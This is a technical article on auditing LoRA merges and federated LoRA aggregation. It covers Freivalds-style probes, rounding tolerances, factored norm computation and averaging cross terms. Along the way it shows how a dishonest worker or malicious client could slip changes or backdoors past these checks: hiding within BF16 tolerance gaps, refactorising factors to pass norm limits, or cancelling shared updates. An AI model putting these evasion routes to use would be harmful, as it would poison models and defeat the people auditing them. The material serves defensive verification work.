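An operator who audits many merges into the same base model could also save work by computing W₀x in advance for a fixed, secret x. *Slalom* does this for neural networks whose weights don't change, and notes that using the same secret n times raises the chance of a missed error by at most a factor of n. That is acceptable when the chance is tiny, but a single probe of zeros and ones can miss an error with probability up to 1/2, so the bound reaches 1 after two audits. The worker may also learn the secret from the verdicts. If it alters one weight in column j and the merge still passes, it knows that x_j is zero. Merbaum and colleagues raise the same general concern about leakage from *Slalom*'s reusable secret. Drawing a new x for each audit avoids the problem, but takes 16.8 million multiply-adds per probe and matrix in the running example.

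The audit does not check whether the adapter should have been merged. If A and B encode a backdoor, a correct merge carries it into W′ and passes. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) screens public adapters before merging by confirming that each one lists exactly the right base model and that its update is not negligibly small. For example, an adapter made for Llama-3-8B is rejected if the base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Freivalds' check would not detect this mismatch, because the worker can correctly add the wrong adapter to W₀.

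Merges into 4-bit models need a different procedure. These models store each weight as one of a few possible values multiplied by a scale shared with its neighbours, so after adding AB the worker has to round every weight back to a permitted value. Li, Wang and colleagues found that this rounding can erase the adapter, because the permitted values closest to the merged weights are often the original ones. After such a merge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions by topic fell from 93.0% to 55.6%. A tolerance loose enough to allow for the rounding could therefore accept a model that had lost its adapter. The operator should audit the merged weights before the worker rounds them, and then test the rounded model's accuracy separately. Repeating the rounding and comparing the bits is reliable only with exactly the same software. Li, Wang and colleagues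 compared outputs in one common 4-bit format and found that no two were identical. Merging into 16-bit weights involves much less rounding, but still enough that an honest merge will generally fail an exact comparison.

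## Setting the tolerance for rounding error

Floating-point arithmetic rounds most results, so A(Bx) and Cx can differ slightly even when C is correct. A server that uses it therefore has to reject C only when the difference exceeds a tolerance, τ. The server rejects correct products if τ is too small, but if τ is too large, whoever supplies C can hide a deliberate change within it.

### Why correct results differ

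A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits, so the processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. For FP32, the standard 32-bit format, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, u is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 then rounds up to 1.0078. The two sides of Freivalds' check add the same terms in different orders, so they can disagree even when C is correct.

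The uploaded factors don't contribute to this error. FP32 and FP64 (64-bit) can represent every BF16 number exactly, so the server can convert A and B without loss and run the check in the wider format. But it can't undo the rounding from computing and storing C.

That last rounding is often the largest source of error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026), a paper on detecting hardware faults in matrix multiplication, explains that modern processors usually add up 16-bit products in FP32 and round only the finished entries. The relative error is then about 2u, however long the sums are. Checking the product before the final rounding can detect errors about a thousand times smaller. An operator can get much of this benefit by asking for C in FP32, checking it, and then rounding it to 16 bits.

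### Gaussian probes

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) adapts the check to real numbers. The verifier draws each entry of x from a standard normal distribution instead of choosing 0 or 1, and accepts C if no entry of A(Bx) − Cx exceeds τ in absolute value.

In exact arithmetic, with τ = 0, a wrong C passes with probability zero. It passes only if the error E = C − AB sends x to zero. The vectors E sends to zero form a space of lower dimension, like a plane in a room, and a random x has zero probability of landing in it.

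With a positive tolerance, small errors can pass. Entry i of Ex is a sum of independent normal variables weighted by row i of E, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of that row. Let σ be the length of the longest row. C passes only if every entry of Ex is within τ, so the probability of a miss is at most

2Φ(τ/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For t independent probes, the bound is this number raised to the power t. (The paper calls a miss a "false positive", while most later work uses that term for a correct product that fails.)

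Ji and colleagues conclude that one or a few probes usually suffice, because they take τ to be close to the machine's rounding precision. With a larger tolerance, the result depends heavily on the size of the error. Take an error of rank one, the hardest kind to detect, and write it as E = δuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and δ is the Frobenius norm of E. Then

Ex = δu(vᵀx),

and vᵀx is a standard normal variable, N. The length of Ex is δ|N|. If the server compares this length with τ, and rounding noise is negligible, one probe misses the error with probability P(|N| ≤ τ/δ).

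| Size of the error, δ | Chance that one probe misses it | Chance that 20 probes all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| τ/3 | 99.7% | 95% |
| τ/2 | 95% | 39% |
| τ | 68% | 0.05% |
| 2τ | 38% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10τ | 8% | 10⁻²² |

More probes help a great deal against errors near the tolerance, but very little against errors well below it.

The formula applies to the length of the whole difference vector. Ji and colleagues' test of the largest entry gives the same probability only if the error lies in a single row. If a rank-one error is spread evenly over 4,096 rows, each entry of Ex is 1/64 of the total length, so at the same τ the error must be 64 times larger to have the same chance of detection. But the largest-entry test can use a smaller τ, because one entry has less rounding noise than the whole vector. It is therefore better for errors concentrated in a few rows, while the length test is better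 for errors spread over many. A server can apply both tests to the same probe with almost no extra computation, using a separate tolerance for each.

### Measured detection rates and running times

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, April 2026) reports measurements of a Freivalds-style check. The experiment changed one entry of a correct FP32 product by a chosen multiple of the tolerance threshold, ran 20 probes, and repeated this 40 times for each size of change on three processors. The check detected none of the changes at a tenth or half of the threshold. At the threshold, it detected 60% of changes on an Apple M5 and 82% on an AMD MI300X and an NVIDIA H100. It detected all the changes at 1.5 times the threshold and above.

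With larger matrices, the detection rate at the threshold was 50% on the MI300X and 47.5% on the H100. The shift on the H100 is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although Veit attributes the shift to the small number of trials. The exact rate at the threshold is best treated as unpredictable.

The measured transition is also sharper than the one in the table above. Twenty Gaussian probes, each tested separately, would detect an error of half the tolerance about 61% of the time, but Veit's check never detected one that small. The measurements fit probes of zeros and ones better, because with those a single wrong entry shows up either at full size or not at all. A server that uses Gaussian probes should measure its own detection rates instead of relying on Veit's.

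Veit also compared the running time of a ten-probe check with that of multiplying two dense n by n matrices. The table gives the check's time as a percentage of the multiplication's.

| Format and size | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, n = 4,096 | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| FP32, n = 32,768 | out of memory | 0.59% | 0.48% |
| BF16, n = 32,768 | not reported | 1.55% | 2.69% |

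These figures depend on batching, which puts all the probes side by side in one matrix and multiplies them all at once. The arithmetic is the same, but the processor makes better use of each number it fetches from memory. On the H100 at n = 4,096, running the probes one at a time took 55% as long as the multiplication itself, and running them as a batch took about 8% as long. Across all the processors and sizes, batching made the check 3 to 17 times faster. The overhead is higher in BF16 because specialised circuits speed up the dense multiplication much more than the narrow multiplications in the check.

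The percentages don't apply to LoRA. At n = 4,096, forming a rank-16 product takes only 1/256 of the arithmetic of the dense multiplication in Veit's test, so the same ten probes would take far longer relative to the multiplication being checked. Memory traffic also adds to the probes' running time. Ten probes need about 0.7% of the dense multiplication's arithmetic, but they took 8.1% of its time on the H100.

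### Calibrating the tolerance

A textbook approach derives the tolerance from an error bound that requires Ku to be at most 0.01, where K is the number of terms in each sum. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, points out that Ku is about 32 for 4,096 terms in BF16 (16 with the definition of u above), so the bound doesn't apply either way. A low rank doesn't solve this, because Bx and Cx still involve sums of 4,096 terms in the running example. The bound does apply in FP32, but it is very loose. Gao and colleagues report that analytical bounds are typically 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual errors.

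The usual alternative is to measure the rounding error of honest products and add a margin:

1. Compute a large number of products known to be correct, with the same device, software, number format and matrix sizes as in real use. Use factors from real adapters if possible.
2. Run the check on each product and record the residual, the difference between the two sides. Dividing it by the size of the result makes products of different scales comparable.
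3. Multiply the largest residual by a margin, such as 2 or 3, to get τ.
4. Add errors of known sizes to correct products and record how often the check detects them.
5. Repeat the calibration whenever the device, software or number format changes.

Alpay and Başaran set the tolerance at three times the largest honest residual. On an NVIDIA Blackwell workstation card, their largest honest residuals, relative to the largest entry of the result, were about 0.0002 for FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16. For BF16 they were 0.0015 to 0.0018 and hardly changed as n rose from 2,048 to 16,384. A second card had residuals up to 26% larger, so each device needs its own calibration. The format also affects which faults the check can detect. Flipping one bit in an FP16 product gave a residual of 0.0020, well above the FP16 tolerance of 0.0006. A BF16 tolerance set the same way would be about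 0.005, so the same residual would pass.

In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a margin of 2 and ten Gaussian probes to check matrix products from an untrusted graphics processor. In both settings they tested, the check detected all 1,000 corrupted results and accepted all 1,000 clean ones. However, they changed each corrupted entry by at least 0.01, so the experiment does not show how the check performs on smaller errors.

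A fixed margin has no definite false-alarm rate, because the largest residual from correct products tends to grow as more products are measured. In Khosla's data it was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ over 500 products and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ over 2,000. Khosla instead fitted a statistical distribution to the largest residuals among about 80 million, taken from 20,000 BF16 products, and chose the tolerance that should give one false alarm per million products. Operators who check many matrices need this precision. Veit saw no false alarms in 500 correct products, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%. At that rate, about one in three audits of a model with 64 adapted matrices would raise a false alarm.

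Even with careful calibration, the check detected only 304 of 400 flips of a single exponent bit, which can change a number enormously, and none of 600 flips in the lowest-order bits. Khosla studied accidental faults and used a fixed vector of ones, which would not be safe against an attacker.

Khosla also describes a programming error that can let a corrupted product pass the check. The product can contain infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which can make the residual NaN. Testing whether NaN is greater than τ returns false, so code that rejects C only when the residual is greater than τ will accept it. The server should accept C only if the residual is finite and at most τ.

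### The gap that BF16 leaves

Anyone who supplies a false C can make it wrong by as much as the whole tolerance, including the part meant for rounding error. To see how large that part can be in the merge audit, suppose the original weights are around 0.02 and AB changes each of them by 0.001, giving AB a Frobenius norm of 4.1. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so storing the merged weights in BF16 moves each one by up to 0.00006. Over the whole matrix, these rounding errors have a Frobenius norm of about 0.14.

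With a margin of 3, the tolerance on the length of the difference would be about 0.43, a tenth of the norm of AB. A dishonest worker could add a rank-one change of norm 0.14 and pass 20 Gaussian probes more than 90% of the time. Keeping the merged weights in FP32 until after the check would make the rounding errors 65,536 times smaller, so the operator could reduce the tolerance accordingly.

Whether an attacker can do harm within such a gap depends on what the check examines. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, audit cloud providers by recomputing parts of a model's computation in protected hardware. They studied activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. In BF16, the differences between two honest computations were often as large as the deliberate changes needed to alter the model's output. They conclude that BF16 errors are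 too large for checks on a model's answers to give meaningful guarantees, and recommend at least FP32, which reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude.

AB is a change to weights, and their results for weights were more reassuring. When they replayed training in BF16, the numerical differences were orders of magnitude smaller than the weight changes their attacks needed. But a more efficient attack than the ones they tried might succeed with smaller changes. They also did not test LoRA merges, where the rounding error depends on the size of the original weights and can be large relative to AB.

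Chen, Zeng and colleagues found that the rounding differences their check allowed did not change the most likely next token in any of four models. Those differences came from honest computation, though, and Jin and colleagues' attacks on activations show that an error of similar size can change the output when an attacker chooses its direction.

### Accuracy and harm are separate

The tolerance τ limits the norm of C − AB, so reducing it forces whoever computes C to match AB more closely. It doesn't restrict the client's choice of A and B. If those factors encode a backdoor and C is computed correctly, the update passes at any tolerance that allows for ordinary rounding error.

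A failed check also does not show that a product is harmful. In one of Alpay and Başaran's tests, a product that nobody had tampered with, computed in the 8-bit format FP8, had a residual of 0.0016 and failed the tolerance of 0.0006 that they had calibrated for FP16. It failed because it was less precise than the check required.

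## Measuring AB directly from its factors

A server that holds A and B can calculate the exact norm of AB, its singular values and its similarity to other clients' products without forming the d by k matrix. The work reduces to r by r matrices, which are 16 by 16 in the running example. Unlike Freivalds' check, these calculations don't require a reference matrix C, so the server can apply them to ordinary client uploads.

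### The norm

The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix P equals tr(PᵀP), where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Setting P = AB gives

‖AB‖²_F = tr(BᵀAᵀAB) = tr((AᵀA)(BBᵀ)),

because moving the first matrix of a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged. AᵀA and BBᵀ, known as Gram matrices, hold the inner products between the columns of A and between the rows of B. Both are symmetric, so the server can get the trace by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

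For example, let A have rows (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 2). Then AᵀA has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and BBᵀ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 10 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 16, so the norm of AB is 4. Computing AB directly confirms this, since its rows are (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 2) and (0, −1, 2), and their squared entries add up to 16. Reversing the signs in the second row of B leaves the norm of B unchanged, but the sum becomes 10 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 24 and the norm of the product rises to about 4.9. A limit on the norm of each factor would not distinguish between these two cases.

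Computing the two Gram matrices takes r²(d + k) multiply-adds, or 2.1 million in the running example. Forming AB takes 268 million, 128 times as many. The server also stores only 2 KiB of intermediate results instead of a 64 MiB product. Measuring 64 matrices from each of ten clients takes 1.3 billion multiply-adds, about a fifth of what a seven-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) uses the same identity during training, in a penalty that encourages adapters to use more of their rank.

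Judging by these figures, composition monitoring largely preserves LoRA's efficiency, at least for checks on size and direction. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank algebra could describe the product, but report that federated systems usually don't constrain it because processing each factor separately is simpler.

Software often forms the product even when it needs only a norm. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, rescales each row of the adapted weight matrix by its length. In *Scaling DoRA*, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026) found that all six major frameworks they examined built the dense product to get those lengths, using about 512 MB of temporary memory for one matrix of width 8192. At rank 512, their factored version needs 15 times less memory in theory, but the measured saving was about threefold because of a temporary buffer for the original weights. On an H200 processor, the factored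 norm alone was 4.8 times slower than a single norm operation on a dense matrix, though the complete system was still faster because it avoided building that matrix. A server's operator should therefore time the whole check on its own hardware instead of relying on the ratio of 128.

The same method also gives the norm of each row of AB. If a_j is row j of A, the squared norm of row j of AB is a_j(BBᵀ)a_jᵀ, which comes to 2, 9 and 5 in the small example. Computing all the row norms takes about as much arithmetic as computing the Frobenius norm, and they can reveal an update that concentrates its changes in a few rows. There is no comparable shortcut for finding the largest entry of AB, although it can't exceed the largest row norm.

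### Similarity between clients

The inner product of two matrices is the sum of their matching entries multiplied together. For the products of clients i and j, it equals

⟨A_iB_i, A_jB_j⟩ = tr((A_iᵀA_j)(B_jB_iᵀ)),

which again takes 2.1 million multiply-adds. Dividing it by the two norms gives the cosine similarity: 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, add up these inner products over all the matrices they examine to compare whole models.

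Comparing all ten clients requires 45 inner products and ten norms. This takes 115 million multiply-adds per matrix, less than half the work of forming a single product. The server can also use those 55 numbers to calculate how far each client's product is from the average of all ten, because squared distances depend only on norms and inner products.

The same formula separates a client's latest change from the work of earlier rounds. In FedIT, clients continue training the shared factors A_g and B_g, so the norm of A_iB_i includes everything the system has learned so far. The change made in the current round has squared norm

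‖A_iB_i‖² + ‖A_gB_g‖² − 2⟨A_iB_i, A_gB_g⟩.

This subtraction can lose precision. If a client changed the product by 0.1% of its norm, the result is about a millionth of the numbers that go into it, and FP32 rounding error could be larger than the result, so the server should convert the factors to FP64 first. Even for ordinary norms, it should explicitly convert 16-bit factors to FP32, because Zelenin and Zhuravlyova warn that switching off PyTorch's automatic choice of precision does not make the calculation run in FP32.

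Refactorisation also doesn't affect measurements of the product. A client can multiply A by 10 and divide B by 10, or more generally replace (A, B) with (AQ, Q⁻¹B) for any invertible Q. This can change the norms and directions of the factors, but it leaves AB the same.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, show how much this ambiguity can matter. They trained classifiers to identify facial attributes in an adapter's training images from its weights alone. Three classifiers that took the raw factors as input scored between 6% and 16% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the attributes, while two methods that accounted for refactorisation scored 49% and 50%. Honest federated clients start each round from the same factors, so their uploads should be easier to compare than independently trained adapters, but a malicious client can choose any refactorisation.

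### Singular values

The Frobenius norm combines into one number how strongly an update acts in each direction. The singular values give these strengths separately, and the largest is the greatest length AB can produce from an input of length 1.

To find them, Han and colleagues use QR factorisations, which split a tall matrix into one with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small triangular one:

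1. Factor A as Q_A R_A.
2. Factor Bᵀ as Q_B R_B.
3. Multiply the r by r matrices to get the core, M = R_A R_Bᵀ.
4. Compute the singular values of M.

Since AB = Q_A M Q_Bᵀ and the two Q matrices preserve lengths, M has the same nonzero singular values as AB. In the small example, these are 3.34 and 2.20, and their squares add to 16. Computing R_A and R_B takes roughly as many multiply-adds as computing the two Gram matrices, and finding the singular values of a 16 by 16 core adds little.

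Sawada and Goyal summarise how evenly an update uses its directions with an effective rank that doesn't require individual singular values. Writing G for (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), it is

tr(G)²/tr(G²).

This measure equals 1 if a single direction carries the whole update, and r if all r directions are equally strong. In the small example it is 256/148, or 1.73. In one study, ordinary LoRA training used a smaller share of its directions as r grew, according to a related measure based on entropy. By that measure, the average effective rank was 361 at rank 896.

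*FraQ* applies similar algebra to the average of all the clients' products. It places their factors side by side, runs one QR factorisation on the side with the smaller dimension, and reads the singular values from a Gram matrix. With eight clients at rank 8 and a LLaMA model of three billion parameters, aggregation took 86.7 milliseconds, compared with 197 seconds for a method that formed and decomposed the dense matrix. Most of that gap probably comes from the dense decomposition, which a server can skip if it needs only a norm. Working with squared singular values loses some precision, but FraQ's compressed results stayed within 0.1% of those from a direct decomposition. The work grows with the combined rank, so ten clients at rank 16 require a Gram matrix 160 entries wide.

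### When random probes are worth using

A server can also estimate the norm with random vectors like those in Freivalds' check. If the entries of x are independent standard normal variables, the average value of ‖ABx‖² is ‖AB‖²_F. Each random vector takes r(d + k) multiply-adds, or 131,072 in the running example, which is a sixteenth of the number needed for the exact calculation.

However, single estimates vary widely. As *Streaming Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with an Application to Scientific Simulation* (2019) explains, the estimate is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, one for each singular value. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/e) for one probe, where e is the effective rank defined above. Averaging t probes divides this by √t.

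| Method | Multiply-adds | Relative error, one direction | Relative error, 16 equal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 probe | 131,072 | 141% | 35% |
| 4 probes | 524,288 | 71% | 18% |
| 16 probes | 2.1 million | 35% | 9% |
| Gram matrices | 2.1 million | rounding only | rounding only |

The errors in the table are standard deviations of the squared norm. At rank r, computing the squared norm exactly takes the same arithmetic as r probes, so there is no reason to use more than a few probes.

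A few probes bound the norm poorly, because an attacker can put the whole update into one direction. As with errors in C, a single probe would miss a rank-one update at ten times the permitted norm about 8% of the time, which matches the bound in *Norm and trace estimation with random rank-one vectors* (2020). By a formula quoted in *Stochastic trace estimation for positive trace-class operators* (2026), about 2,300 probes are enough to measure a rank-one product's squared norm to within 10% with 99% reliability, but they take 146 times the work of the exact calculation. *Hutch#* (2026) introduces an estimator whose number of matrix-vector products grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² for a relative error ε, but it can't improve on an exact calculation that takes as much work as 16 probes. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa,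 2026) gives the general rule that a deterministic method is preferable when it is as fast and as accurate.

Probes become worthwhile when the combined rank is large. Suppose a server wants the norm of the average product of 100 clients at rank 16. Placed side by side, the clients' factors have an inner dimension of 1,600, so computing the Gram matrices takes about 21 billion multiply-adds, nearly as many as the 27 billion needed to form the average. Twenty probes take 262 million. As in Freivalds' check, the server must draw the probes after it has stored the uploads.

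Sketches also help when the server never receives the factors. In Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues' *SEFORA* (2026), clients multiply their updates by shared random matrices and send the results, which the server can add up even if the clients use different ranks. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) estimates norms from compressed updates because each multiplication is resource-intensive inside its privacy protocol.

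### What limits on the factors already guarantee

Checks on A and B do restrict AB. Suppose the server requires A to lie within γ of a mean M, and B within γ of a mean N, both in Frobenius norm. Writing A = M + E and B = N + F gives

AB − MN = EN + MF + EF,

so AB lies within γ‖M‖ + γ‖N‖ + γ² of MN. If M and N have norm 1 and γ is 0.1, the limit is 0.21.

Whether 0.21 is a small distance depends on how large MN is. If the whole norm of both M and N lies in one shared direction, MN has norm 1. If it is spread evenly over r perpendicular directions, MN has norm 1/√r, or 0.25 at rank 16. So aligned factors can give a product √r times larger than evenly spread factors of the same norm, which is 4 times larger in the running example. A client that submits aligned factors would pass a limit on factor norms, but a limit on ‖AB‖ set from honest clients' products could catch it. The norm of trained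 adapters isn't spread evenly, so the real gap is probably smaller.

If the server also requires both factors to stay close to their means, the attacker can change AB less. In the evenly spread case, replacing ‖M‖ and ‖N‖ with the largest singular values of M and N, which are both 0.25, sharpens the bound. AB can then differ from MN by at most 0.06, about a quarter of MN's norm. If the attacker puts the whole change into one existing direction, the product's Frobenius norm rises by only 9%, from 0.25 to 0.27, but its largest singular value nearly doubles, from 0.0625 to 0.1225. A server that already limits each factor's distance from its mean would therefore gain more from checking the product's largest singular value than from adding a Frobenius norm bound.

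Checking the product can't replace checking the factors if the server averages A and B separately. A client could submit an enormous A and a tiny B whose product is ordinary, and its A would dominate the average.

### Setting limits for each layer and round

One limit for the whole model would be too loose for some layers and too tight for others. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) found that the first layer and the final classifier were fairly stable across clients with different data, while the middle layers varied too much to be used for detecting poisoning. Norms also change during training. Bao and colleagues measured updates after 10 to 200 training steps and found that the updates grew substantially whether the model was learning to comply with harmful requests, refuse them or do ordinary tasks. Dong and colleagues point out that a server with layer-specific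 limits must know how sensitive each layer is and keep recalibrating the limits as the model changes.

The following procedure is untested on GAP or any other attack, but it combines these points with methods that other systems use:

1. Before federated training, run simulated clients on trusted data. Vary the amount and type of data and the number of training steps.
2. For each adapted matrix and round, record the norm and largest singular value of the change in AB. Use the results to set an absolute ceiling.
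3. In each real round, measure the same quantities for every client and find their median for each matrix.
4. Find the median distance of the clients' values from that median, and multiply it by 1.48 to estimate the standard deviation.
5. Set the limit a chosen number of standard deviations above the median, but never above the ceiling.
6. Shrink or review an update that exceeds the limit, and reject it only if there is other evidence against the client.

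The limit uses medians because attackers can inflate an average and standard deviation. Suppose eight honest clients have norms of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.8, and two attackers both have norms of 9. A limit set at the average plus 2.5 standard deviations would be 10.4, so both attackers would pass. The median is 2.45 and the median distance from it is 0.30, which gives a limit of 3.56, and both attackers exceed it. *Thermo-FL* (2026) likewise resets its norm bound each round from robust statistics, and notes that this protection fails if malicious clients dominate those statistics. The ceiling in step 5 stops attackers from raising the limit gradually over many rounds.

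Testing many matrices makes false alarms common. If an honest client has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit on each of 64 matrices, and the results are independent, it has a 47% chance of exceeding the limit on at least one. The server can require stronger evidence before flagging any single matrix, or sum the squared norms across all matrices and test the total.

Honest clients with unusual data are the hardest to accommodate. A hospital that treats a rare disease, or the only client whose users write in Hausa, may need a larger update because the shared model fits its data less well. That update can look like an attack, and rejecting it would exclude examples that the other clients can't supply. Giving every client the same number of training steps would remove one cause of large norms that has nothing to do with attacks. Shrinking an oversized update is also less harmful than rejecting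 it, since multiplying A by the limit divided by ‖AB‖ reduces the product's norm to the limit and keeps its direction. This works directly when each client uploads a fresh adapter. If clients continue training the shared factors, scaling A would also shrink the changes from earlier rounds, and shrinking only the latest change can produce a matrix of rank 2r, which the server would have to compress before averaging.

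## Checking the update that the server applies after averaging

Checks on each client's product protect the model only if they also limit the update that the server applies. They may not do so under factor averaging, because the server multiplies the average A by the average B, and the result includes products of one client's A and another client's B.

### The terms that per-client checks miss

With N clients of equal weight, the model receives

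ĀB̄ = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j A_iB_j.

With ten clients, the product of the averaged factors has 100 terms. Per-client checks cover only ten of them, the clients' own products A_iB_i. The other 90 are cross terms, such as A_1B_2. In *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026) give the weights of these terms when clients count unequally. If client i has weight p_i, its own product has weight p_i² and each cross term A_iB_j has weight p_ip_j. They call the cross terms "chimeric" because different clients trained the two factors on different data.

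Cross terms are not always harmful. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, argue that they become much larger than the real updates as the number of clients grows. But if ten clients submitted identical factors, all 100 terms would equal AB, and so would the result. The error depends on how much the clients disagree, as an exact formula from Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, makes clear. An equivalent form is

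ĀB̄ − (1/N) Σ A_iB_i = −(1/N) Σ (A_i − Ā)(B_i − B̄).

The difference is zero if all clients submit the same matrix for either factor. Singhal and colleagues found that, among honest clients, the difference was larger in the model's early layers and after longer local training, and that it shrank over successive rounds.

Two scalar examples show what can go wrong. Let d = k = r = 1, so each client submits a pair of numbers (A, B).

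| Client 1 | Client 2 | Clients' products | Average of the products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

If two clients submit the factors (A, B) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), both products are zero, but averaging A and B separately changes the model by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Replacing each 1 with 100 would change the model by 2,500, with both products still zero. Limiting the clients' products therefore doesn't limit the applied update, but limiting their factors does. If every A has norm at most a and every B has norm at most b, the norm of ĀB̄ is at most ab.

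If two clients submit the factor pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each pair's product would change the model by 1, but the factors average to zero, so the model doesn't change. Both pairs have the same norms, so any norm check that accepts an honest client with those norms accepts both.

### Refactorisation changes the average

The cancellation is a case of refactorisation. Replacing (A, B) with (AQ, Q⁻¹B), where Q is orthogonal (it rotates or reflects without stretching), preserves the product and the norms of both factors, but it can still change the averages.

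Suppose nine of ten clients return the shared factors A and B unchanged, and the tenth submits one of the pairs below.

| Tenth client's factors | Its own product | Its factor norms | Update applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | AB | unchanged | AB |
| (−A, −B) | AB | unchanged | 0.64 AB |
| (100A, B/100) | AB | 100 times larger and smaller | 9.82 AB |
| (10A, 0) | 0 | 10 times larger, and zero | 1.71 AB |

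A client that reverses the signs of both its factors removes 36% of the shared update without changing its own product. Five such rounds would leave 11% of the update if honest training did not restore the rest. The client can also reverse just one column of A and the matching row of B, which weakens only the part of the update that passes through them. A suitable reflection can do the same to any single direction in the adapter's r-dimensional inner space. An attacker might use this to weaken a particular learned behaviour, if it could find a direction responsible for it.

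Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested how much damage refactorisation can do on its own. They trained RoBERTa-Large, a text-classification model, with honest clients that each applied a new random rotation to their factors before every upload. Accuracy on SST-2, a two-way sentiment test, averaged 54%, compared with 95% for ordinary factor averaging. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, it fell from 87% to 32%. Both results are close to guessing, although the rotations never changed a client's product. Because every client rotated its factors, the experiment does not measure what a malicious minority could achieve.

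In *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (May 2026), Chen, Liu and Zhu require a server's rule to be gauge-invariant, meaning that its output stays the same however the clients refactorise their updates. Factor averaging is not gauge-invariant. They distinguish this failure from inexact aggregation, which is the difference between ĀB̄ and the average of the products. A rule can be inexact and still give the same output for every factorisation of the same updates.

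Their own method, GLoRA, meets the requirement by finding a set of directions that the clients share and combining the updates within it. The proof has three steps:

1. Multiplying A_i by an invertible Q_i leaves the space spanned by its columns unchanged, so the shared directions that the server computes from these spaces are also unchanged.
2. Each product A_iB_i is unchanged.
3. The applied update depends only on the shared directions and the products, so it is unchanged too.

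In a validation experiment, existing methods that average factors were sensitive to refactorisation, while GLoRA's inconsistency was close to zero. The benefit for honest clients was modest. On five language tests with three clients and very uneven data, GLoRA averaged 81.9% and FedIT averaged 81.0%.

Honest clients' factors also diverge. In *Align Before Aggregation*, Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with eight clients and scored how closely the directions spanned by each client's B matched the server's reference directions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. By round 10, the median score was well below 1 even when all the clients used the same rank. When ranks differed widely, many scores fell below 0.5. A server therefore can't treat unusual directions in B as evidence of an attack.

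All these studies assume honest clients. Judging from the algebra, a malicious client could use refactorisation to pass norm checks, but no published attack on federated LoRA appears to have tested this.

### Which product to measure

A server that keeps factor averaging should measure ĀB̄ as well as each client's product. The same formulas for the norm and singular values work for Ā and B̄, and they take no more work than for one client. The server can measure ĀB̄ before it broadcasts the new factors, and keep the old ones if the result exceeds its limit.

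The server should compare the result with both the last shared product and the starting model. The change since the last round reveals any sudden jump. The distance from the starting model matters because GAP makes many small changes, each of which may look normal.

Measuring each client's change from the shared product A_gB_g also makes it possible to limit the total. If client i changes the shared factors by E_i and F_i, the change in its product is

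E_iB_g + A_gF_i + E_iF_i,

and the change that the server applies is

ĒB_g + A_gF̄ + ĒF̄,

where Ē and F̄ are the averages of the E_i and F_i. The first two terms are exactly the averages of the clients' corresponding terms. Only the last differs, because it multiplies the average changes instead of averaging the clients' E_iF_i. If the server requires every E_i and F_i to have a norm of at most γ, this difference has a norm of at most γ². So if no client changes the product by more than c, the server's change is at most c + γ². With γ = 0.1, cross terms can add only 0.01 to the limit in one round.

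Limiting both the factors and the products therefore closes most of the gap, provided that honest factors stay near the broadcast ones. Li and colleagues assume that attackers will keep their factors close to the broadcast ones to avoid detection. A server can instead require this closeness, which would exclude the client that reversed both signs, since the distance between its factors and the broadcast ones is twice their norm. But if honest factors drift as much as Qiao and colleagues' measurements suggest, the server needs a larger γ, which weakens the guarantee.

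The same algebra qualifies Dong and colleagues' explanation that GAP works partly through cross terms. If the factor limits were tight, most of the harmful change in any round would already appear in the malicious clients' own product changes, in the terms E_iB_g and A_gF_i. Checking those changes might then be more useful than the explanation implies. Dong and colleagues did not report the sizes needed to settle this.

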